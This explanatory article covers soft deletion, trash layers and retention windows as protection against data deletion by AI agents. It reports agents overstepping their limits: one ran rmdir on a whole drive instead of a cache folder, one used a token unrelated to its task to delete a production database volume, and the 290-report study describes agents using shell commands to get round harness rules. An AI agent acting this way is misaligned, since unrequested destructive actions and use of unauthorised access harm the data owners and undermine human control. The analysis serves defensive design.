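# Soft deletion, tombstones and trash as safety defaults for autonomous AI agents

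## What deletion does, and what makes it recoverable

Soft deletion removes data from normal use but keeps it restorable for a time. The most familiar example is the trash folder on a desktop computer, and databases, email services and cloud storage also have versions of it. After a hard delete, by contrast, the system offers no way to get the data back. AI agents, AI models that carry out tasks by operating other software, now delete files, database rows and cloud resources on people's behalf, often in ways that bypass the trash. How well soft deletion protects people from an agent's mistakes depends on design details that most users never see.

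### Files and rows

Even a hard delete usually destroys very little immediately. A file consists of disk blocks that hold its contents and a directory entry that gives those contents a name. Linux man-pages' *unlink(2)* describes the basic Linux operation for deleting a file, which removes a name. If that was the file's last name and no running program has the file open, the system frees the space for reuse. If a program has it open, the file remains without a name until that program closes it. None of these steps overwrites the contents.

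For a while, the old contents remain in blocks that the system treats as empty, where recovery tools can find them. O'Reilly's *Trash Talk* describes how this worked under DOS, Microsoft's operating system before Windows. To delete a file, DOS changed the first character of its name and zeroed its entries in the table that tracked disk space. An "undelete" command put both back if no other file had taken the space. According to the manual for GNU's *shred*, a tool that overwrites files to make them unrecoverable, a busy and nearly full system can reuse freed space within seconds.

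Files deleted from a solid-state drive usually can't be recovered. When a user deletes a file, the operating system sends the drive a command called TRIM, which lists the addresses that no longer hold useful data. TRIM doesn't erase the data itself, and what happens next depends on the drive's internal logic, but *What TRIM, DRAT, and DZAT Really Mean for SSD Forensics* (2025), from the forensic software vendor Elcomsoft, considers the data most likely gone. *Empirical analysis of solid state disk data retention* (2011) tested 15 solid-state drives and one hard disk. With TRIM working, the researchers could recover nothing in most cases. Under an operating system without TRIM, they recovered anywhere from none to all of the blocks, depending on the drive, so this kind of recovery is too unpredictable to rely on.

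Databases also keep deleted rows for a time, but for a different reason. A transaction (a group of operations that take effect together) that began before a deletion may still need to read the old row. MySQL's *InnoDB Multi-Versioning* explains that the InnoDB storage engine treats a deletion as an update that sets a "deleted" bit on the row, and physically removes the row later, in a step called a purge. PostgreSQL's *Routine Vacuuming* describes a similar approach, in which the old version of a row stays in place until a cleaning process called VACUUM reclaims its space.

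These lingering rows are not a substitute for soft deletion. While a transaction is still open, a user can cancel it and the rows come back. Once it has committed, ordinary queries can no longer reach them, and how long they remain depends on other transactions and when VACUUM runs, not on whether anyone might want to undo the deletion. PostgreSQL's TRUNCATE command empties a whole table immediately and leaves nothing for VACUUM to clean up.

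### Three states and four choices

What soft deletion adds to all this is a promise. The system keeps track of the deleted object and offers a supported way back. An object in such a system is always in one of three states. It is live while people and programs can use it normally, soft-deleted while it is hidden but restorable, and purged once the system offers no way to get it back. Three transitions connect the states:

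| Transition | From | To | Usual trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Live | Soft-deleted | A user, a program or an agent |
| Restore | Soft-deleted | Live | Someone who has noticed a mistake |
| Purge | Soft-deleted | Purged | A timer, a shortage of space, or a command |

A hard delete takes an object from live to purged in one step. The system offers no way to restore a purged object, but its blocks may survive for a while, and GNU warns people who want a file gone for good that backups and mirrors may still hold copies. Those copies lie outside the three states, and getting one back means fetching an older version from somewhere else.

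The retention window, W, is the time between the soft delete and the purge. If someone notices a mistaken deletion after time D and needs a further time R to restore the object, they can recover it if D + R is less than W. This assumes that the deletion sent the object to the trash, that nothing purged it early, and that the restore returns what the owner actually lost.

Each of those conditions corresponds to a choice that the designer makes, sometimes without noticing:

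- **At which layer the trash sits.** It can belong to the desktop, to an application, to a database, or to the storage service underneath them all. A trash catches only the deletions that pass through its own layer, so one that belongs to the desktop never sees a command that goes straight to the filesystem.
- **How long it holds things.** The window can be a fixed number of days (30 in Gmail's trash), or it can last until space runs short or until somebody empties the trash.
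- **Who may purge.** If whoever deleted an object can also empty the trash, a second wrong command finishes what the first one started.
- **What a restore returns.** The contents alone may be of little use without the name, the location, the access permissions and the links from other data.

### The desktop trash

Apple's Lisa, an office computer with a mouse and icons, had a Wastebasket on its screen. Apple announced the computer on 19 January 1983 for delivery that May, according to Call-A.P.P.L.E.'s *The Legacy of the Apple Lisa Personal Computer*. Atlas Obscura's *Why Only Apple Users Can Trash Their Files* recounts that an early drawing of the Wastebasket showed a battered alley can with flies buzzing around it, which some of the stodgier members of the team disliked.

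According to Apple's *Lisa Owner's Guide* (1983), a discarded object stayed in the Wastebasket until the owner threw away something else from the same disk or the computer needed the space. Owners could usually recover the last object, or set of objects, they had discarded, but nothing earlier. This protected people who noticed a mistake immediately, but not those who deleted something else from the same disk first.

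The Macintosh, released in January 1984, had the same feature and called it the Trash. Early versions lost the contents of the Trash whenever the machine restarted. System 7, released in 1991, was the first to keep everything there until the user emptied it. In 1988, Apple sued Microsoft and Hewlett-Packard because their systems resembled its own. Apple lost on nearly every point, but the judges found that one of Hewlett-Packard's wastebasket icons looked too much like Apple's. Atlas Obscura credits this finding with deterring competitors from using trash can icons ever since.

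Microsoft's version, the Recycle Bin, arrived with Windows 95. Its mechanism was simple. According to a University of Richmond help page, Windows moved each deleted file into a directory called RECYCLED, renamed it, and recorded it in a hidden file named INFO. Users could restore anything they had deleted since they last emptied the bin.

The same page says Windows 95 sent "all deleted files" to the bin by default, but this was true only of files that people deleted through the desktop. Microsoft's *How to bypass the Recycle Bin when deleting files* lists holding Shift while pressing Delete and typing the DEL command at a prompt as ways around the bin. Files deleted from a network drive never went there. Microsoft recommended the bypass for large batches, since moving many files to the bin and then emptying it amounts to deleting them twice. That advice is reasonable for someone who is sure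 about the deletion, but it meant that the largest deletions were the most likely to skip the bin.

### How an agent deletes

An AI model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when a program called the harness connects it to tools such as a shell (which runs typed commands), a file editor or a web API (which lets one program operate another over the network). The model writes a tool call, a structured request such as "run this shell command". The harness runs the command and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. To delete a folder, a model typically requests the shell command "rm". The harness runs it, and the filesystem unlinks every file inside without moving any to the desktop's trash.

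The route is therefore the first, and probably the most important, difference between an agent's deletion and a person's. A graphical interface moves the files a person deletes to the trash by default. The command line doesn't, but people who use it have generally learned to be careful, sometimes by losing files.

The difference in volume between agents and people is more a matter of degree. Either can remove thousands of files with one command that has a wrong path, but an agent may issue hundreds of commands in a session, and nobody reads them all. Speed matters partly because, within a minute of a bad deletion, an agent may have written new files over the freed space or done more work based on the files that remain.

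Deletion by an agent can also increase D, the time to notice. Someone who deletes a file by hand at least knows they deleted something, but the owner of files that an agent deleted may not find out until they notice something missing. A window that is more than long enough for a person's own mistakes can therefore be too short for an agent's.

### Google's three layers

Software was deleting data quickly, in bulk and unattended before AI agents existed. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter of the company's book on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large services running), draws on its engineers' years of experience with such deletion. The chapter is a useful precedent for AI agents, though its main cases date from 2011 to 2013, because much of it concerns ordinary programs that deleted the wrong data while no one was watching.

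Google classifies data losses by root cause (user action, operator error, application bugs, infrastructure defects, faulty hardware or a site disaster), scope (wide or narrow) and rate (all at once or gradual). Six causes, two scopes and two rates make 24 combinations, and no single defence covers them all. An agent's mistakes can fall under more than one of these causes. An agent that works through a user's account makes something like a user's error, and one that writes faulty clean-up code creates an application bug.

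Google also reviewed 19 of its own data recovery efforts. Software bugs caused the most common user-visible losses, which involved deletion or a loss of referential integrity (one record pointing to another that no longer exists). The most difficult cases were small-scale corruption or deletion discovered weeks to months after the bug was released. Google doesn't give counts for each type of loss or describe its method, so the study can't support a percentage. The sample also probably leans towards serious cases, since a user who restores a message from the trash doesn't trigger a recovery effort. Still, losses discovered that late are a problem for any design that relies on a short recovery window.

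Google's answer is three layers of defence, each meant for losses that are rarer than those the layer before it handles.

The first is soft deletion, which Google divides into more stages than most companies do. A trash folder is the main protection against users' own errors. When a user empties it, the service marks the data as deleted and hides it from everything except administrative tools, so support staff can still restore it. This hidden stage is the main protection against developers' errors. Storage that Google offers to outside developers can have a further stage, "lazy deletion", in which the storage system keeps data for up to a few weeks after an application deletes it, but the application can no longer access it. If an agent clears out somebody's mailbox, the mail might be recoverable from the trash folder, but recovering data that an agent deletes by calling a storage service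 directly requires the later stages.

Backups are the second layer. Google says teams should judge them by whether anyone can load them back into the running application quickly enough to matter, and should test this continuously. It also says that replicas, the synchronised copies of data that many systems keep, are no substitute for backups, though operators sometimes feel they are better. Replicas protect against a broken disk or a fire, but not against a mistaken deletion, because the system copies the deletion to every replica, probably before anyone can step in.

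The third layer is early detection, in which programs regularly check that the stored data is still consistent. Gmail's checks take no more than 24 hours to catch bugs that introduce inconsistencies. In the arithmetic above, soft deletion provides W and early detection shortens D.

A failure at Google Music tested the second and third layers. On 6 February 2012 the service first ran a redesigned program for removing tracks that users had deleted. A month later a user reported that songs were being skipped. Engineers found that the program had wrongly removed about 600,000 audio references, affecting 21,000 users. The program was the purge step, and it had moved objects directly from live to purged.

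Tape backups held 436,223 of the lost tracks, and Google had to truck in thousands of tapes to retrieve them. The program had destroyed the other 161,000 or so before any backup ran. Most of those were store-bought or promotional tracks whose originals survived elsewhere, and Google's software on users' devices uploaded the rest again. Google later added monitoring for runaway deletion. It suggests an alarm on the total deletion rate across all users, set at an extreme level such as ten times the 95th percentile of past rates, because individual users' rates vary too much to be a useful signal.

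Google's finding that is perhaps most relevant to agents is that the most devastating sudden deletions came from developers who didn't know the existing code and were working on something related to deletion, especially programs that process data in large batches. A coding agent working in an unfamiliar codebase is in a similar position. Google responded by building soft deletion into the storage interface and making sure it was switched on, so that newcomers would find it hard to write code that bypassed it. Google reports that this default saved clients of Blobstore, its service for storing large files, from much worse losses on multiple occasions.

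## Where the trash sits: desktop, command line, API or storage

Google built soft deletion into its storage interface. On a personal computer, the trash is implemented at a much higher level, in the desktop software, so files that an agent deletes with rm don't go there. Cloud services can have a similar gap, because a website's delete button and the equivalent API call may run different code.

A file's owner usually doesn't know which route an agent took to delete it, and the agent may try several in one session.

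### How a file gets into the Recycle Bin

When someone selects a file in Windows Explorer and presses Delete, roughly this happens:

1. Explorer passes the file's path to the Windows shell and requests a deletion that the user can undo. (The Windows shell is the part of Windows that provides the desktop. It is separate from the command shells that agents use.)
2. The Windows shell moves the file into a hidden recycle folder on the same drive and records its original name and location.
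3. Explorer displays the contents of these folders as the Recycle Bin. Restoring a file moves it back.

Step 2 is a move, so the filesystem doesn't delete anything until someone empties the bin or it runs out of room.

The request for an undo in step 1 is optional. According to Microsoft's *SHFileOperationW function (shellapi.h)*, the older Windows shell function for this job deletes a file permanently unless the programmer sets the FOF_ALLOWUNDO flag, which sends the file to the bin. A program can also skip the Windows shell and call DeleteFile, a more basic function that Microsoft recommends to programmers who want a guarantee that a file won't end up in the bin. One of Microsoft's programming libraries lets programmers choose between the bin and permanent deletion, and permanent deletion is the default according to Microsoft's *RecycleOption Enum*.

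| Route | Default result | How to use the bin instead |
|---|---|---|
| Delete key in Explorer | Recycle Bin | Already does |
| SHFileOperation | Permanent | Set FOF_ALLOWUNDO |
| Library methods with RecycleOption | Permanent | Choose SendToRecycleBin |
| DeleteFile | Permanent | Not possible |
| rmdir or del at a prompt | Permanent | Not possible |

The rmdir command removes a folder by going through its tree and having the filesystem remove each file and then each folder. It never calls the Windows shell, so it has no undo flag to set. In 2008, a user of the text editor Emacs complained on a mailing list that it had deleted a needed file without using the Windows bin. Michael Ekstrand replied that recycle bins are "a shell-level niceism", and that Emacs just has the operating system delete the file. Linux works in much the same way. Its main desktops have a trash too, Ekstrand added, but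 it belongs to their file managers.

A graphical interface doesn't guarantee a trash either. *Blender file explorer hard deletes data*, a bug report about the 3D graphics program Blender, describes a file browser that looked like any other but deleted files permanently. Ask Leo!'s *Why Aren't Deleted Files Always Moved into the Recycle Bin?* points out that removable flash drives typically have no recycle folder, and that Windows can't recycle a file larger than the recycle folder on its drive. Windows Explorer typically shows a warning before it deletes such a large file, but a command doesn't.

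### The Antigravity case

Google launched Antigravity, a programming tool in which an AI agent writes and runs software, on 18 November 2025. The company advertised it to hobbyists as well as professional developers. Within weeks, a user reported on Reddit that the agent had erased his entire D: drive. According to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), he was a photographer and graphic designer from Greece who asked to be called Tassos M. He knew a little web programming and wanted a tool that would let photographers rate their pictures and sort them into folders by rating.

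Tassos was running Antigravity in Turbo mode, which lets the agent execute commands without asking the user. TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized* recounts that he asked it to clear the project's cache, a folder of temporary files. The agent ran rmdir on the root of the D: drive instead of on the project folder. When he asked whether he had ever given it permission to do that, the agent replied that he had not and called the deletion "a critical failure on my part". The recovery tool Recuva couldn't restore his media files, but he already had most of the lost data backed up on another drive.

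The rmdir command doesn't use the Recycle Bin, with or without its quiet flag, /q. The agent, however, said that /q had bypassed the bin, and TechRadar likewise wrote that the flag meant "no file recovery". According to Microsoft's documentation, which doesn't mention the Recycle Bin, the /s flag makes rmdir delete a folder and everything inside it, normally after asking for confirmation. The /q flag suppresses that question and works only together with /s.

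The /q flag removed the chance to type "no", but it didn't make the files unrecoverable. They would have been just as unrecoverable if the agent had left the flag out and someone had typed "yes". A harness that refused to run any command containing /q would therefore be the wrong repair. It would bring back the question, which an agent can often answer by itself, and deleted files would still not go to the bin. In the notation of the previous section, the retention window W was zero, so it made no difference how quickly Tassos noticed.

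Similar accidents continued in 2026, and many began with a badly formed path. Windows has two command shells that treat quotation marks and backslashes differently, so a path passed from one to the other can shrink to the root of the drive. A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, described such an accident on its forum in *Agent ran rmdir /s /q on Windows and deleted user profile data*. The command deleted most of the user's home folder, including the desktop and documents. Neither the recycle bin in OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage service, nor Windows System Restore brought the data back. In *Agent wiped D*, another report on that forum, 80 GB disappeared without passing through the Recycle Bin, and the only folders that survived were those that running programs had open.

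### A study of 290 public reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were issues on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of security flaws (11). The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). The collection excludes duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

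They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits that demonstrated a way to attack, and 83 as weaknesses without a demonstrated effect. To label the causes and effects, they analysed 100 reports by hand and defined categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, which let them compare its labels with their own on the first 100. They reviewed the agent's output by hand and refined the definitions as they went, but in describing the method they don't report how often the agent's labels differed from theirs.

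The figures on harm come from the 207 incidents and exploits, and each excludes reports in which the relevant fact was unknown. Writes were the most common kind of harm, at 44%. For example, agents overwrote source files with placeholders or cut files down to zero bytes. Deletions made up 39% and leaks of secrets 17%, so even a trash that caught every deletion would have missed most of these cases. Overwriting a file doesn't put the old version in the trash, because the file is still there under the same name, and a trash can't make a leaked password secret again.

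Among cases where the researchers could tell whether the owner could recover, 40% involved permanent losses (23% total and 17% partial). Another 29% took substantial effort to fix, such as restoring from backups, and 31% were easy to fix, for instance with Git, which most programmers use to keep earlier versions of their code. Git wouldn't have helped in every case, because the harm extended beyond the project folder in 42% of the reports.

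The most relevant finding for where the trash should sit is what the researchers call the shell loophole. A harness can enforce rules on its built-in tools for reading, editing or deleting files, because its own code carries out those operations, but the rules don't apply to commands that the model runs through the shell. An agent blocked from using the delete tool can still run rm, and one blocked from reading a file can print its contents with cat. This happened in 77 of the 290 reports.

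Not all 77 involved deletion, and some were weaknesses that had caused no known harm. But the same loophole would defeat a trash that a harness attached only to its own delete tool. A harness could also search each shell command for dangerous words, but filters of this kind failed in 52 reports. Blocking rm still leaves unlink, find with its -delete option, Python's os.remove and many other ways to delete a file. Zhong and colleagues conclude that protection should act on what happens to the files rather than on the text of the command, and they built a filesystem called YoloFS to do this.

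All these percentages come from public reports, which aren't a random sample of agents' mistakes. Someone who gets a file back in ten seconds has little reason to write about it, so the 40% is probably higher than the share of all such mistakes that are unrecoverable. But most of the reports came from programmers on GitHub, who are more likely than other people to have earlier versions of their work, and this biases the figure in the other direction. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where the timing was known. That is almost certainly too high for agents' mistakes in general, since people can't report a loss they haven't noticed. The study also has no count of the sessions that went well, so it can show that agents get around tool rules repeatedly and across products, but not how often this happens per session or which harness is safest.

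### PocketOS and Railway

The files in that study were on people's own computers. In April 2026, an agent deleted a company's database from a cloud service that already had a trash feature.

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental companies, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its database on Railway, a cloud hosting company, in a volume (a disk that the host provides over its network). On Friday 24 April, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in PocketOS's test environment. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, which nobody had asked it to do.

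The agent needed an API token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it in a one-line request that called volumeDelete, Railway's API operation for deleting volumes, on the volume that held the live database. Crane said this took nine seconds.

When he asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and hadn't checked. A model's later explanation of an action isn't a reliable record of what caused it, although this one fits the facts. A few days later, Railway staff member Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He made a similar point about the API, which treated production and test volumes the same.

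Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that the tokens had no scopes, so every one was "effectively root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, limited to one workspace or one project, that Crane could have chosen. He also concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave Crane's token access to the whole account. Crane didn't know that a token he had made for domain names could delete a database.

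#### The window that the API lacked

Railway had introduced a trash for volumes eight months earlier, in August 2025. *Changelog #0252* (2025) announced that owners could restore deleted volumes with one click for 48 hours. But this protected only volumes deleted through the dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems. A volumeDelete call still destroyed the volume immediately.

Railway knew about the difference. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had lost a production database through the same call. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) described how two volumes attached to the same place stopped the database from starting, and how an attempt to fix this deleted the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and that the API "bypasses this safeguard". The documentation did say the call was permanent,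 so in a sense everything was working as designed. The post describes the deletion as the customer's own and doesn't mention an agent, which suggests that the gap was dangerous for people too.

Simplified code in Abdelwahab's engineering post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, gives some idea of how such a gap arises. The function for deleting a volume applies the 48-hour delay only if the caller requests it and supplies the user's identity and an identifier for the batch of changes that includes the deletion. Otherwise, it deletes the volume immediately. The API call may not have run this exact function, but immediate deletion was the default in both cases. Windows programs similarly have to set a flag to use the Recycle Bin, whereas Google had made soft deletion the default in its storage interface.

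Anyone making a destructive change through the dashboard also had to be an administrator and, if they had set up two-factor authentication, to pass it. A request made with a stolen or borrowed token is not subject to these checks.

#### What happened to the backups

Crane initially reported that the call had deleted the database "and all volume-level backups". He reasonably believed this because the dashboard showed no backups and Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes them all. The newest copy he could find was three months old. He contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything.

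That Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the three-month-old copy and spent the day helping his clients reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab explained that the old API route had performed a cascading delete, which removes a record and the records that depend on it. This made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. He added that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, even for customers who don't set up their own.

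He doesn't say which copy Railway restored. He says the company fixed the problem by delaying "the delete on the backups themselves", which suggests that the old code did more than hide them. So the first reports were wrong about the final outcome, but Crane may have been right that the call endangered his backups as well as the database.

However, the first version of the story is still in circulation. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the call had wiped all of PocketOS's backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in a public incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, still lists the loss of all backups and "significant data loss". A count of permanent losses based on entries like this would wrongly include the PocketOS case. The incident did cause harm, though,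 because the businesses went through a weekend without their records.

In the previous section's terms, the time to notice (D) was minutes at most. The time to restore (R) was about three days, because recovery depended on Railway's staff finding a surviving copy. The dashboard's trash would have cut R to roughly the time it takes to click a link.

#### The change

Railway had already given volumeDelete the same 48-hour window when Abdelwahab's post appeared on 29 April. It announced the change on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) and attributed it to the PocketOS deletion. The company also said it would revisit how customers choose a token's scope.

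### What moving the trash fixes

If the same agent found the same token today and sent the same request, PocketOS would have two days to undo the deletion. The main advantage of a trash at the API or storage layer is that it covers every request that leads to the same operation, whether it comes from an agent, a script or a person who picked the wrong volume. Nobody needs to predict which command an agent might write. Railway also emails a restoration link when a customer deletes a volume, so the owner may learn about an agent's deletion before anything breaks.

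Other companies place the trash at this level too. Roboflow sells tools for training image-recognition models, and its *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a 30-day trash that lets users delete and restore items through its website, API and command line. Users can still empty the trash early, which raises the question of who should have permission to do so. NetApp's storage software keeps a deleted volume in a recovery queue for at least 12 hours by default. However, Akamai's *Delete a volume* warns that the company's API call for this "cannot be undone", so an agent that works with several providers may have a trash at one but not another.

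Even a well-placed trash catches only deletions made at its own layer. In May 2026, a Railway customer lost a database's entire contents to DROP SCHEMA CASCADE, a command that removes a whole group of tables and everything that depends on them. docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked for the kind of recovery that PocketOS had received. The reply was that the two cases were very different, since this volume was intact and working normally. The volume was indeed intact. A database stores its tables as data on the volume, so dropping them registers as ordinary disk activity, and no volume enters the trash. The customer accepted the explanation but said that Railway's post about PocketOS had arguably given the impression of wider protection.

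A smaller difference in wording, between "delete" and "wipe", can matter just as much. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported accidentally replacing a database volume. According to the reply, the old volume could be restored within 48 hours through an emailed link if it had been deleted, but there was "no path forward" if it had been wiped, which empties the volume but keeps it in place. Railway's *Backups* warns that wiping also deletes all the volume's backups. An agent trying to clear out a database could easily choose either operation.

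The same limit applies to files. Storage that keeps deleted files may not keep the old contents of a file that an agent overwrites, and overwriting was the most common harm in the 290 reports. To undo an overwrite, the storage must also keep earlier versions. For databases, Railway's guide to protecting Postgres recommends point-in-time recovery, which continuously archives a log of changes so that the customer can rebuild the database as it was just before a bad command. The customer has to enable it in advance.

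Lower layers also tend to restore larger objects. A user can restore a single photograph from a desktop trash, while a trash for volumes restores a whole disk as it was when someone deleted it. That is ideal if the disk itself was deleted, but little help to someone who needs one table from a database that has kept running.

Finally, moving the trash out of sight can confuse whoever is doing the deleting. In August 2026, a Railway customer, meirelon, tried to remove an unused volume through the command line and the API. Both reported success, but the volume kept appearing in the list. After five attempts, including attaching the volume to a new service and deleting that service, meirelon posted *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, reporting this as a bug. The first attempt had worked, and Railway was keeping the volume for 48 hours before deleting it permanently. The dashboard didn't show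 the volume because it no longer belonged to any service, and the success message didn't mention the 48-hour window. An agent in the same position might well keep looking for a more forceful way to delete it. The customer suggested a message along the lines of "queued for deletion — retained for 48h", so that an agent or a person would know that the deletion had worked and could still be reversed.

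## Marking database rows as deleted

A trash for whole volumes can't restore a single row to a running database. Many applications therefore keep deleted rows and mark them as deleted. They add a column to each table, usually called `deleted_at`. When somebody deletes a row, the application writes the time into that column and leaves the rest of the row unchanged.

### Two tables and three commands

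Suppose a shop keeps its customers and their orders in PostgreSQL:

```sql
CREATE TABLE customers (
  id          bigint PRIMARY KEY,
  email       text NOT NULL UNIQUE,
  deleted_at  timestamptz
);

CREATE TABLE orders (
  id          bigint PRIMARY KEY,
  customer_id bigint NOT NULL REFERENCES customers ON DELETE CASCADE,
  total       numeric NOT NULL,
  deleted_at  timestamptz
);
```

In a live row, deleted_at is NULL, meaning it has no value. UNIQUE prevents two customers from sharing an email address. REFERENCES creates a foreign key, which requires every order to belong to an existing customer. ON DELETE CASCADE makes the database delete a customer's orders whenever it deletes the customer.

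Ada is customer 1. The application deletes her, lists the remaining customers and brings her back like this:

```sql
UPDATE customers SET deleted_at = now() WHERE id = 1;   -- delete
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE deleted_at IS NULL;       -- list
UPDATE customers SET deleted_at = NULL WHERE id = 1;    -- restore
```

Restoring a row takes one line because the row never left the table. A scheduled job should eventually purge old rows with a real DELETE, but Alex B, in *The challenges of soft delete*, bets that a significant share of projects never set one up. Automated clients make the buildup worse. Alex B has seen Terraform, a tool that configures cloud systems, delete and recreate the same records on every run until the database held millions of soft-deleted rows.

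### How the pattern breaks

Every later query needs the filter `deleted_at IS NULL`, including queries written years later. Libraries such as paranoia, for the web framework Ruby on Rails, add it automatically, but only to queries that pass through them. *The hard truth about soft deletion* points out that anyone who writes raw SQL has to remember the filter. Its author, Hall, says she has never worked on a codebase where everybody actually followed an "everybody remember to always do X" rule.

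Ruby Weekly's *The Day Soft Deletes Caused Chaos* describes an expensive failure at an events ticketing company. Customers could claim a seat for five minutes while they paid, after which a background job deleted the claim and released the seat. An engineer who was moving deleted claims into a separate store removed the paranoia library, overlooking that it also hid deleted claims from queries. The job then began processing deleted claims and released seats that people had paid for. The company sold the same seats at a Shawn Mendes concert several times, did the same at other events around the world, and had to refund hundreds of double bookings.

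The engineer now advises against soft deletion altogether, while conceding that the change should have gone out in smaller steps and that automated tests should have caught the error. (The engineer also contributes to Bemi, a change-tracking tool that the article recommends instead.)

Now suppose that Ada, having deleted her account, comes back and registers again. The database refuses, because her hidden row still holds her email address. The usual repair is a partial unique index, which, as PostgreSQL's manual explains, enforces uniqueness only among the rows that meet a condition:

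```sql
ALTER TABLE customers DROP CONSTRAINT customers_email_key;
CREATE UNIQUE INDEX live_email ON customers (email)
  WHERE deleted_at IS NULL;
```

Ada can now register a new account, but the one-line restore of her old account will fail as long as the new one exists. Somebody has to decide which account to keep or how to merge them.

Foreign keys cause a subtler problem, because their delete rules run only on a real DELETE, which this pattern never issues. When Ada's row is marked as deleted, she disappears from the customer list, but her orders stay live and keep counting towards revenue. The database will also accept a new order for her, since her row still exists.

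Evil Martians' *Soft deletion with PostgreSQL* describes this problem in a nearly identical schema of users and orders. The software consultancy first added a rule, a PostgreSQL feature that rewrites commands before they run, to turn each DELETE on orders into an UPDATE. Deleting a user then failed with an error, because the foreign key tried to delete the user's orders and the rule rewrote that command too. With a similar rule on users, the deletion succeeded, but the user's orders weren't marked as deleted. The consultancy needed a third rule to mark a user's orders whenever the user is marked.

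Hall warns that if an application uses paranoia for a parent record but not for the records that depend on it, deleting the parent hides the parent but permanently deletes the dependent records.

Even when the application hides the orders correctly, restoring Ada with one line returns a customer with no visible orders. Restoring every order with her number would go too far, since it would bring back one that she had deleted herself weeks earlier. The timestamp helps here. In PostgreSQL, now() gives the time at which the current transaction began, so a customer and orders hidden in the same transaction carry identical timestamps:

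```sql
UPDATE orders SET deleted_at = NULL
WHERE customer_id = 1
  AND deleted_at = (SELECT deleted_at FROM customers WHERE id = 1);
```

This has to run before Ada's own row is restored, because restoring that row clears the value this depends on. Some applications use a true-or-false column instead of deleted_at, but that column can't distinguish the two kinds of hidden order.

### Taking the filter out of people's hands

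A view is a saved query that programs can use as if it were a table. If a view shows only live rows, nobody who uses it has to remember to filter out the deleted ones. The view's name affects whether people use it by default. Evil Martians renamed the real table to _orders and gave the view the old name, so existing code gets only live rows without any change. Dashbit's *Soft deletes with Ecto and PostgreSQL* leaves the table as orders and calls the view visible_orders. The application's own code uses the view, but a newcomer who queries orders gets the deleted rows as well. With either naming, an account with permission to read the real table can bypass the view.

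Row-level security closes that route by attaching the filter to the table itself. But according to PostgreSQL's manual, superusers and, normally, the table's owner bypass it, so it normally doesn't restrict an agent that connects with the owner's password. Uniqueness and foreign-key checks also bypass it, according to *行安全性策略*, a copy of an older PostgreSQL manual on a Chinese site.

If a row-level security policy hides deleted rows from an account, that account can't mark a row as deleted with an ordinary UPDATE, because PostgreSQL requires that the account still be able to see the row after the change. The usual workaround is to mark the row through a function that runs with its owner's permissions.

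### Leach's alternative

The programmer Brandur Leach thinks this effort is misplaced. Simon Willison's *Soft Deletion Probably Isn't Worth It* summarizes Leach's essay of the same title, which argues that the column isn't worth the complexity and risk it adds to all other queries. Leach wrote a follow-up some months later, after moving most of his code away from deleted_at. He had kept it on only a couple of core tables, where he wanted to retain deleted records for an exceptionally long time for debugging.

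His replacement is a single table called deleted_record. Each entry holds the name of the original table, the row's identifier, the time of deletion and a full copy of the row in JSON, a text format for structured data. Programs still use the ordinary DELETE command. When the database removes a row, a trigger (code the database runs automatically after a given event) writes the copy into deleted_record. Each table that needs protection gets a trigger that calls the same short function, which works for any table.

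On the shop's schema, this avoids most of the problems. No query needs a filter, Ada's email address becomes available immediately, and the foreign key deletes her orders as designed. Those deletions also fire the trigger, so the archive gets a copy of each order.

Restoring her takes more work, because someone has to turn the JSON back into rows and insert the customer before the orders. The insertion can fail if the tables have changed since. Leach accepts this because he doesn't expect anyone to use the table for undeletion, and he says undeletion "probably wouldn't work" with deleted_at either. In Alex B's experience recoveries do happen, but Alex B thinks nobody will ever read 99% of archived records. The special-purpose restore code Alex B has seen was always a buggy, partial copy of the code for creating records.

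The 99% figure is a rule of thumb, and it matters less than it appears to, since most backups also go unread. The value of keeping deleted rows depends on how much harm losing the remaining 1% would have done, and whether the owner could have recovered it some other way. Leach's evidence for his own design is also informal. He reports months without a single problem and says the change has "undoubtedly" prevented dozens of bugs, but he doesn't count them.

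Alex B would also start a new project with an archive table, and adds two columns that record which deletion caused each entry. With them, a support worker can find every order that was deleted because Ada was. But the published function sets the cause only once per transaction, so if one command deletes both Ada and Vladimir, the archive wrongly attributes Vladimir's orders to Ada's deletion.

### Why some teams keep the column

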